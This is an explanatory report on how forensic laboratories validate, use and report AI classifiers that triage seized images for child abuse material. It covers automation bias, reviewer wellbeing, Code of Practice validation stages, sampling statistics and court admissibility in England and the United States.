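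Scores can also affect how people see an image without changing their final decision. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, randomly assigned confidence scores to faces that a program had supposedly matched to a suspect. The 149 members of the public who took part thought the face with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify that person as the offender. The paper also describes an experiment in which professional fingerprint examiners saw lists of possible matches in random order. They spent longer on the print at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

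Some fingerprint examiners have proposed that laboratories hide the scores and shuffle the list. A laboratory searching for abuse material would lose the benefit of seeing likely files first if it shuffled everything. It could instead divide the files into large batches by score, shuffle each batch and hide the scores until the reviewer has decided. It could also mix a random sample of unflagged files with the flagged ones, because reviewers who know the software has cleared a file may look at it less carefully.

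The laboratory should still keep the scores for disclosure and later checks. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. Reviewers may similarly hesitate to contradict a recorded score, so managers should tell them that disagreeing with the software is part of the job.

### Fuller review and harm to staff

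Staff who review more files can find more victims, but they can also be exposed to more abuse material. Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, reviewed 33 studies and found that roughly 20% to 30% of staff had high levels of symptoms such as traumatic stress. The studies had conflicting results on whether the amount of exposure affects these symptoms.

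*The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 500 American investigators, examiners and others whose work exposed them to such material. How long and how often they had viewed it was unrelated to their mental health. But people who often saw material with violence beyond the sexual assault had slightly more symptoms of traumatic stress, and those who viewed at least 5,000 videos a month had slightly more depression and anxiety. These results don't show that exposure is safe, because the survey took place at one point in time and relied on volunteers, and the people whom the work harmed most may already have left.

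Viewing more files may also expose reviewers to fewer additional abuse images than the number of files suggests. On the example device, viewing every unflagged file would take almost eight days but add only ten abuse images to the 190 on the flagged list, unless manipulation had hidden more. The main burden would be the time and the strain of searching for something so rare.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found that blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26% but made pictures much harder to interpret. A reviewer looking at a blurred picture may therefore miss the same image that the classifier missed. Software that lets reviewers uncover as much of a blurred picture as they need to make a decision is more promising.

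Greyscale preserves more of the picture than blurring, but it is unclear how well it protects staff. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found that greyscale eased the emotional impact of live content review, but that reviewers struggled with full blurring. Lewitzka (2026) describes the evidence for both measures as limited and mixed, and recent research on content moderation suggests that they do not prevent harm. A laboratory could offer greyscale if reviewers can switch to the original whenever they are unsure.

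Surveys cannot show which measures work. In Mitchell and colleagues' survey, people who often took breaks had slightly fewer symptoms of traumatic stress, and those who turned the sound down or off reported better wellbeing. People who shrank the images had more symptoms of traumatic stress, perhaps because those already in distress were more likely to shrink them. Only two of the 500 respondents often changed images to black and white, too few to judge whether it helped.

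Rotating staff through other duties limits how much each person sees, but it exposes more people and can leave difficult images to less experienced reviewers. If the radiology results also apply to this work, those reviewers would be more easily swayed by a wrong score. Only 4.2% of Mitchell and colleagues' respondents worked in agencies with rotation or time limits, and their mental health showed no clear difference from that of the other respondents. None of the 33 studies that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed tested an intervention. A laboratory that introduces rotation should track both staff wellbeing and missed files, and keep experienced reviewers available for uncertain images.

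Changes to how managers run the work may matter more for reviewers' mental health than changes to the images. In the American survey, control over assigned work and access to an officer wellness programme were more strongly linked to good mental health than breaks or muted sound. Managers can give reviewers some control by letting them choose when to view the most distressing files, as long as someone examines those files before a delay puts a child at risk.

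## How laboratories validate a classifier and report its results

Before a laboratory uses a classifier to select which files reviewers open, the laboratory needs evidence of how often the classifier is wrong and a plan for the files it does not select. In England and Wales, a statutory Code of Practice governs how laboratories produce that evidence. Version 2 of the Code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. The Regulator is the official who sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases and can prohibit an organisation from doing work that puts justice at substantial risk.

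### Which uses of a classifier the Code covers

The Code covers using an off-the-shelf triage tool to screen devices and decide what to seize or examine first. It also covers identifying files by their known hashes. Laboratories that do this work need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The Code does not cover categorising indecent images manually or screening the devices of convicted offenders who are under supervision.

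A laboratory that uses a classifier to prioritise devices is clearly screening them. The position is less clear when the laboratory extracts the data and an investigator then reviews it with approved software. The Forensic Science Regulator generally treats that review as outside the regulated activity. If the software contains a classifier that sorts or hides pictures, the step most likely to miss an image could go without formal validation.

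The rules on CCTV and specialist video work are stricter. Laboratories that use video analysis tools must validate them, assess their detection and false-alarm rates on the actual task, and report the results to whoever commissioned the work. The same standard would suit image classifiers used on seized devices.

On 2 February 2026, the Forensic Science Regulator's advisers discussed how AI review tools fit the existing Code and how police should assess them before adoption (*Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting*, 2026). One member worried that police were being offered a lot of new technology without enough testing. The group also asked a subgroup to review a proposed framework for digital triage, because people disagree about what counts as triage and how to interpret its results. The Regulator suggested that the Code may need to support tools that help with grading, since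 repeated exposure to abuse material is harming staff. Any new version of the Code issued in 2027 would need proposals by the end of 2026.

A laboratory need not wait for an answer. It can validate any classifier that affects which files people see, whoever operates it.

### The ten stages

*Method validation in digital forensics* sets out ten stages. The table applies them to a triage classifier.

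| Stage | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| 1. User requirements and specification | States what the tool must find, in which file types, and whether anyone will review the files it does not flag |
| 2. Review of the requirements | Checks that investigators, prosecutors and technical staff understand them in the same way |
| 3. Risk assessment | Lists how the tool could miss or wrongly flag a file, and what would catch each error |
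| 4. Acceptance criteria | Sets the minimum recall and maximum false-alarm rate before testing |
| 5. Validation plan | Chooses the test images, their number, the staff and the equipment |
| 6. Validation exercise | Runs a fixed version of the tool and records every result |
| 7. Assessment against the criteria | Asks someone independent of the tests to compare the results with the criteria |
| 8. Validation report | Records the version, settings, test data, results and limitations |
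| 9. Statement of completion | Summarises in plain language, on no more than two sides of A4, what the tool can and cannot do |
| 10. Implementation plan | Arranges training, control of updates and continued testing |

The current Code lists eleven steps, mainly because it separates the user requirements from the specification. According to the February minutes, the older guidance no longer fully matches the Code, so a laboratory should use the guidance for explanation and check its procedure against the Code.

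### Deciding what the tool is for

Under the Code, each user requirement should be a single testable statement of what the method will do. "The tool must help investigators find abuse material" is too vague to test. "The tool must flag at least 95% of still images that trained officers would place in Categories A to C" can be tested if the laboratory has suitable images.

The most important requirement to specify is whether anyone will review the unflagged files. A laboratory might validate a classifier for sorting files and then, as its backlog grows, stop reviewing those that score below the threshold. It would then be using the same software for a different purpose and would need new validation evidence.

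A classifier used for triage still needs validation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers*, a general guide to validation, applies to screening and intelligence as well as evidence, because officers act on the results. A screening test does not have to meet the standard of a final identification, but the laboratory has to show that it is good enough for screening.

The guide also warns that people may use the same word differently. Sensitivity means recall in a screening test, but in chemical analysis it can mean the smallest amount that a method detects. A requirement for a "highly sensitive" classifier should therefore be restated as a recall figure before testing starts.

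### Assessing the risks

*Method validation in digital forensics* divides misleading results into incompleteness, inaccuracy and misinterpretation. It takes these categories from an error-mitigation paper by the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for digital examiners. Incompleteness, the failure to find all the data, is probably the most common of the three. Courts seldom comment on it because missed evidence rarely comes before them.

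The assessment should also cover deliberate manipulation. Under inaccuracy, the guidance covers whether a method detects and compensates for corrupted data, including deliberate edits made before the laboratory receives the item. The guidance also directs laboratories to concentrate on realistic risks. Manipulation belongs among them because suspects have a motive and experiments have shown that it can work. If there are no documented cases of a suspect misleading a police classifier this way, that could justify a low estimate of how often it happens.

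Both guides recommend failure mode and effects analysis. Assessors score each possible failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely it is to go unnoticed, then multiply the three scores. They judge severity as if no later check would catch the error. The scores below are illustrative and use a scale of 1 to 5.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Likelihood of going unnoticed | Product |
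|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags a harmless file | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| The tool misses a relevant file through ordinary error | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| The tool misses a relevant file because of manipulation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

False alarms are the most common error but have the lowest risk score, because a reviewer who opens the file will usually notice the mistake. Missed files score much higher, even when manipulation is rare. The laboratory can do little about a suspect's motives, so it can best reduce the risk by making missed files easier to notice.

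The guidance warns against simply accepting that a search will miss some evidence. The missed files could help the defence as well as the prosecution, for instance by showing that someone else used the device.

### How many test images are enough

Laboratories must set acceptance criteria before they test, so that nobody can choose a pass mark to suit the results. If a criterion includes an error rate, they also need to work out how many samples they need to demonstrate it.

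A laboratory that requires recall of at least 95% can test a tool on 59 images and pass it only if it finds them all. A tool with a true recall of exactly 95% would pass only 4.9% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so a pass is reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that recall is higher than 95%. But a tool with a true recall of 97%, which meets the requirement, would miss at least one image and fail about 83% of the time.

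With a larger test, the laboratory can allow some misses. If it tests 1,000 images, it could pass a tool that misses no more than 38. A tool with a recall of 95% would still have less than a 5% chance of passing, but one with a recall of 97% would pass about 94% of the time. These calculations assume that the images are independent, which isn't true of frames from the same video.

The laboratory should set a separate criterion for altered images, such as a minimum recall on altered copies or a maximum fall in recall from the originals. If a tool found 970 of 1,000 ordinary images but only 40 of 100 altered ones, its combined recall would be 92%, and a reader given only that figure would not know that the tool had missed most of the altered images. If no available tool meets the criterion, the laboratory can still use a classifier to sort files, but it has a strong reason not to use one to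 discard them.

A validation criterion should not require a tool to find every relevant file in real casework. *Method validation in digital forensics* advises against agreeing to a 100% requirement unless the data set was designed for testing and its exact contents are known.

### Test data and stress tests

The test images should resemble the files the laboratory receives, which means pictures from phones, cameras and chat apps, with a realistic range of ages, sexes, skin colours and lighting. The harmless images should include those the classifier is most likely to flag wrongly, such as adult pornography and family beach photographs. AI-generated images need their own group.

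The Forensic Science Regulator warns that a large sample can give a false sense of completeness if it leaves out combinations of factors that affect the method. Thousands of well-lit pictures of young girls, for instance, would provide little evidence of how well the tool handles dark pictures of teenage boys. The laboratory should report recall for each important group and state which groups had too few images to judge.

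A stress test uses data chosen to expose foreseeable weaknesses. Some test images should have gone through the ordinary changes caused by copying and sharing, and others should carry deliberate alterations of the general types researchers have studied. Authorised staff should make and test these images inside a secure system, as described earlier, and keep the details of successful alterations restricted.

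Many laboratories lack the skills or the legal authority to stress-test a classifier. They could ask a national body with lawful access to abuse material to run the test on the exact version they plan to use. A vendor's test on lawful explicit images is a weaker substitute.

Under the Code, laboratories should start with simulated casework and move on to real material where the law allows. To use real material, they need permission from those responsible for it, normally the police and the prosecuting authority. A new classifier may find abuse images that the original examination of a closed case missed, and one of them may show a child whom nobody has identified. The laboratory should decide before testing whom it will tell about such findings and how quickly.

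### Keeping the tested version fixed

A validation result applies only to the configuration the laboratory tested, which includes the trained model, the threshold, the software that prepares each image and the method for selecting frames from video. The laboratory should record all of these, and can store a cryptographic hash of the model file to confirm later that the file has not changed.

If the tool fails a criterion, the method has failed validation under the Code, and the laboratory must either abandon it or amend it and reconsider how much of the study to repeat. Lowering the threshold after seeing the results counts as an amendment. The Forensic Science Regulator also asks laboratories to consider whether repeating the test on the same images would fit the method to those images. A laboratory should therefore reserve some images that nobody has used to choose a model or a threshold.

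Every software update raises the same problem. The Code warns that even a patch to one tool can affect another tool that uses its output. A like-for-like replacement or minor change may need only a risk assessment and a short check, but a change that could affect the results requires revalidation. A newly trained model almost always requires revalidation for this reason.

An update can improve a classifier's overall detection rate and still make some results worse. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 test images and the new one finds 960. The new version may have found 35 images that the old one missed, but failed to find 25 that the old one had found. If most of those 25 show teenage boys, the laboratory may not want the update. Staff should compare the two versions image by image and check the threshold again, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new model as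 in the old one.

Cloud services are harder to control, since the provider may be able to change the model without the laboratory's involvement. The contract should let the laboratory stay on a named version and require the provider to give notice of changes, with enough time to test them. Without these terms, the laboratory cannot be sure that the model it validated is the one used to examine a suspect's files.

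*Method validation in digital forensics* also recommends continued testing to detect drift in performance. Staff can run the same small set of test files at regular intervals. A fixed model should give the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger change suggests that someone has altered the software or its settings. This test will not detect changes in the pictures that suspects keep, so the laboratory also has to add recent casework to its test collection.

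### Using another organisation's tests

Few laboratories can run a full study of every tool. A laboratory can instead rely on tests by a vendor, another police force or a national body if it reviews the records, confirms that the tests match its own use and shows that its staff can operate the method. Even with a vendor's certificate, the laboratory must sign its own statement of completion, and an independent person must assess whether the results meet the criteria.

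SWGDE publishes minimum requirements for testing digital forensic tools, and NIST publishes detailed evaluations of particular products. Such tests can show whether software performs a defined function, while the British process assesses whether a complete method, including the people who operate the tool and the checks they make, is fit for a stated purpose. A test of the classifier alone would give the same result whether or not the laboratory later reviewed the unflagged files. *Method validation in digital forensics* describes NIST's evaluations as a great help but no replacement for validation.

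Sharing validation studies would help smaller laboratories. Members of the Regulator's group observed in February 2026 that the effort spent on validation is sometimes out of proportion to the risk, and that clearer guidance on adopting other organisations' studies could reduce that effort. A central study would be particularly useful for abuse-material classifiers because few organisations can lawfully assemble the test images. Each laboratory would still have to check the tool on its own equipment and understand the limitations found in the central study.

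### Layering the checks

According to the Code, using several software tools or manual checks can reduce the risks in a method. For abuse images, a laboratory can combine hash matching, two classifiers, the context of each file and a review of a sample of unflagged files. It should also test the combination as a whole.

Hash matching should come first, since it identifies known images without a classifier. If 120 of the 200 relevant images on the example device are in the hash database, 80 remain. A classifier with 95% recall would find 76 of these and miss four.

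A second classifier with a recall of 90% would find three or four of the four images that the first one missed if the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, but perhaps only two if their errors overlapped. The second tool's recall on the images the first one missed is therefore more useful than its overall recall. Two products built on the same base model or trained on the same images are likely to share weaknesses, including vulnerability to manipulation, so the laboratory should ask vendors where their models came from.

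Staff can also use the known images to test the classifier quickly on each device. If they run it on the 120 hash matches, it should flag about 114. If it flagged only 60, that would suggest a problem with the software, its settings or the way it handles that device's files. A good result is less informative because exact matches are unaltered copies of database images, so they don't test how the classifier handles altered files, and because the developers may have trained it on the same database.

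File context can lead reviewers to images that both classifiers missed. When an officer confirms an abuse image, the examiner can open other files that were in the same folder, came from the same app or were saved at about the same time. This check does not depend on an image's score, so it can find manipulated images as readily as others. It works less well if the user kept files in many places or if no tool has found a first image.

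The tools will sometimes disagree, as when a perceptual hash links a file to known material but both classifiers score it as harmless. A person should look at the file, but the disagreement does not prove manipulation, since the match could be a coincidence or the classifiers could have made an ordinary error. Under the Code, deciding whether someone took steps to conceal data is a matter of interpretation, so the examiner who gives that opinion must be competent to do so.

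### Sampling the unflagged files

An unflagged-file sample is a random selection of files that no tool flagged, which a person then reviews. It is the only one of these checks that can estimate misses without relying on another tool or a lead from elsewhere on the device.

In the original example, the classifier flags 4,186 of the 200,000 images and leaves 195,814 unflagged, ten of which are relevant. If a reviewer opens 3,000 unflagged images at random, each of those ten has a 1.5% chance of being among them (3,000 divided by 195,814). The chance that the sample contains none of them is about 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, so the reviewer has only about a 14% chance of finding at least one.

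The reviewer is much more likely to find a missed image if the classifier missed all 200 relevant images, because the chance that the sample contains none of them is then less than 5%. The table shows the chance of finding at least one missed image, assuming that the reviewer recognises any that appear.

| Relevant images missed | Sample of 3,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 41% |
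| 20 | 27% | 65% |
| 50 | 54% | 93% |
| 100 | 79% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 95% | Over 99% |

At the earlier rate of 25,000 images a day, a reviewer can check 3,000 images in about an hour and 10,000 in just over three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten missed images, the reviewer would have to open about 50,700, which would take two days. A modest sample works well for detecting widespread failures, such as a broken setting or manipulation across a whole collection, but poorly for finding a few missed images.

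A sample with no relevant images cannot prove that none remain. If a reviewer finds no relevant images in a sample of 3,000 files, the remaining files could still include up to about 190 at the 95% confidence level. The classifier has found 190 on this device, so its recall could be as low as about 50%. An examiner who said the sample confirmed 95% recall would badly overstate the result.

Finding one relevant image in a sample of 3,000 unflagged files is a serious warning, but it gives only a rough idea of the number missed. That rate suggests about 65 in all the unflagged files, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 360. The laboratory should decide in advance how to respond. It could search the unflagged files with another tool, enlarge the sample or review everything, depending on the risk to children and the time available. Adding the one image to the case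 and closing the examination could leave other relevant images undiscovered.

Staff may also find it useful to choose some files deliberately, such as those just below the threshold. They should count these files separately, because the calculation above applies only to a random sample. A sample taken only from near the threshold would miss manipulated images with very low scores. Mixing the random files with flagged ones helps limit automation bias.

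Pooling samples from many cases makes missed images easier to detect. If 50 devices each had ten missed images and a reviewer sampled 3,000 unflagged files from each, the laboratory would expect to find seven or eight in total and would almost certainly find at least one. Pooled results can therefore reveal an ordinary miss rate that no single sample could measure. The laboratory still needs the result for each device, because an average across all 50 could hide manipulation on one suspect's computer.

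### What the report should state

A report should let a prosecutor or defence lawyer work out which files were examined by the software, by people or by neither. It should name the tool and its version, the threshold, the error rates from validation and the kinds of file on which the tool performed badly. It should also state the number of unflagged files, the size and result of any sample, and any files the software could not open.

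For the example device, the main finding could read:

> The laboratory searched 200,000 images with [name of tool], version 4.2, at a threshold of 0.80. In validation, this version flagged 95% of abuse images and 2% of harmless images. It flagged a smaller share of abuse images that testers had deliberately altered. Examiners viewed all 4,186 flagged images and identified 190 as indecent images of children. They also viewed a random sample of 3,000 unflagged images and found no further indecent images. Nobody viewed the other 192,814 images, which may include indecent images.

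The last sentence is as important as the count of 190, because without it a reader could easily take "the software identified 190 images" to mean that the device held 190. Similarly, if the tool flags nothing, an examiner can report that it did not flag any images, but not that the device contains no indecent images, because the result cannot support that claim.

The Code requires laboratories to report the effect of uncertainty where relevant, in both factual reports and expert opinions. Formal reports must also state whether the work complied with the Code. If it did not, an annex must address staff competence, the validity and documentation of the method, and the suitability of the equipment and working environment. A laboratory that is still piloting a classifier must disclose this.

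These declarations are not required for oral updates or for early reports that support an interview or investigative strategy. An examiner may therefore tell an officer by phone that triage found nothing, and the officer may return a device or release a suspect without seeing the caveats. Laboratories could give staff a standard sentence for such calls that includes how many files nobody has reviewed.

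### Challenges in England and Wales

When an officer has viewed an image and the court can see what it shows, the classifier's error rate has little bearing on whether that image is unlawful, because the software only led the officer to it. The classifier's reliability matters when someone relies on a result that no person has checked, such as a software count of abuse images or a claim that the rest of the device was clean. The defence might make the second claim as readily as the prosecution, and the Code applies to experts on both sides.

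Breaking the Code does not automatically exclude evidence. The CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code*, written for the first version of the Code, tells prosecutors to judge each case separately. Courts may take non-compliance into account, and the CPS expects them to consider how reliable the evidence is, how much of the case depends on it, whether another expert disputes it and whether a direction to the jury could deal with the concern.

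The Criminal Practice Directions, which guide judges in England and Wales, list other factors relevant to a classifier that a court may consider, such as the validity of the expert's methods, the margin of uncertainty, and whether the expert had complete information. If manipulation is an issue in the case, an expert who has recall results only for unaltered images should say so.

A classifier that works well for moderating a social network still needs evidence that it works on seized devices, where the files and the consequences of error are different. The Forensic Science Regulator cites a similar warning from *Lundy v The Queen*, an appeal from New Zealand in which the Privy Council cautioned against assuming that an established diagnostic technique would be reliable in a criminal trial without further verification.

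The defence may ask for the validation records, so laboratories have to prepare them with disclosure in mind. A vendor's claim of commercial confidentiality does not override disclosure law. If a vendor refuses to release information that the case requires, the laboratory may be unable to use the method. A purchasing contract should therefore secure access to test results, version histories and known limitations before the tool is used in casework.

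Stress test results are harder to disclose because a full account of the successful alterations could help offenders. The laboratory should keep the complete record and tell the prosecutor that it exists. English courts can allow prosecutors to withhold sensitive material on public-interest grounds, but the laboratory should not make that decision alone. A summary of the general types of alteration and the change in recall will often be enough for the defence to question the result.

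### Challenges in the United States

U.S. federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance. Some state courts give the most weight to general acceptance.

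The figures in a validation report have to match how the classifier's results are used. A 2% false-alarm rate may be relevant if the prosecution relies on a flag that nobody checked, but it does not help a court judge a claim that no relevant files remain. That claim depends on the classifier's recall and on what people did with the unflagged files.

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the scientific evidence manual for American judges, advises courts to ask whether a model is being used for the purpose its designers intended and whether the people deciding the facts understand its limits. Each component of an AI system may be open to challenge, so lawyers could question a triage tool's training data, model, threshold or image-preparation software. Case law on AI was still limited when the chapter appeared, and Baker and Hobart expect courts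 to keep examining each system on its own facts even as precedents accumulate. A ruling that admitted one version of a classifier would therefore be weak support for admitting a retrained version, or the same version for a different use.

American defendants can also seek the records behind a result. Federal criminal procedure gives them access to scientific test reports held by the government if the reports are material to the defence or the prosecution plans to use them at trial. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The defence would have good reason to ask for a laboratory's own tests if they had shown that a classifier often flagged a certain kind of harmless picture and the police had obtained a warrant based only on such a flag.
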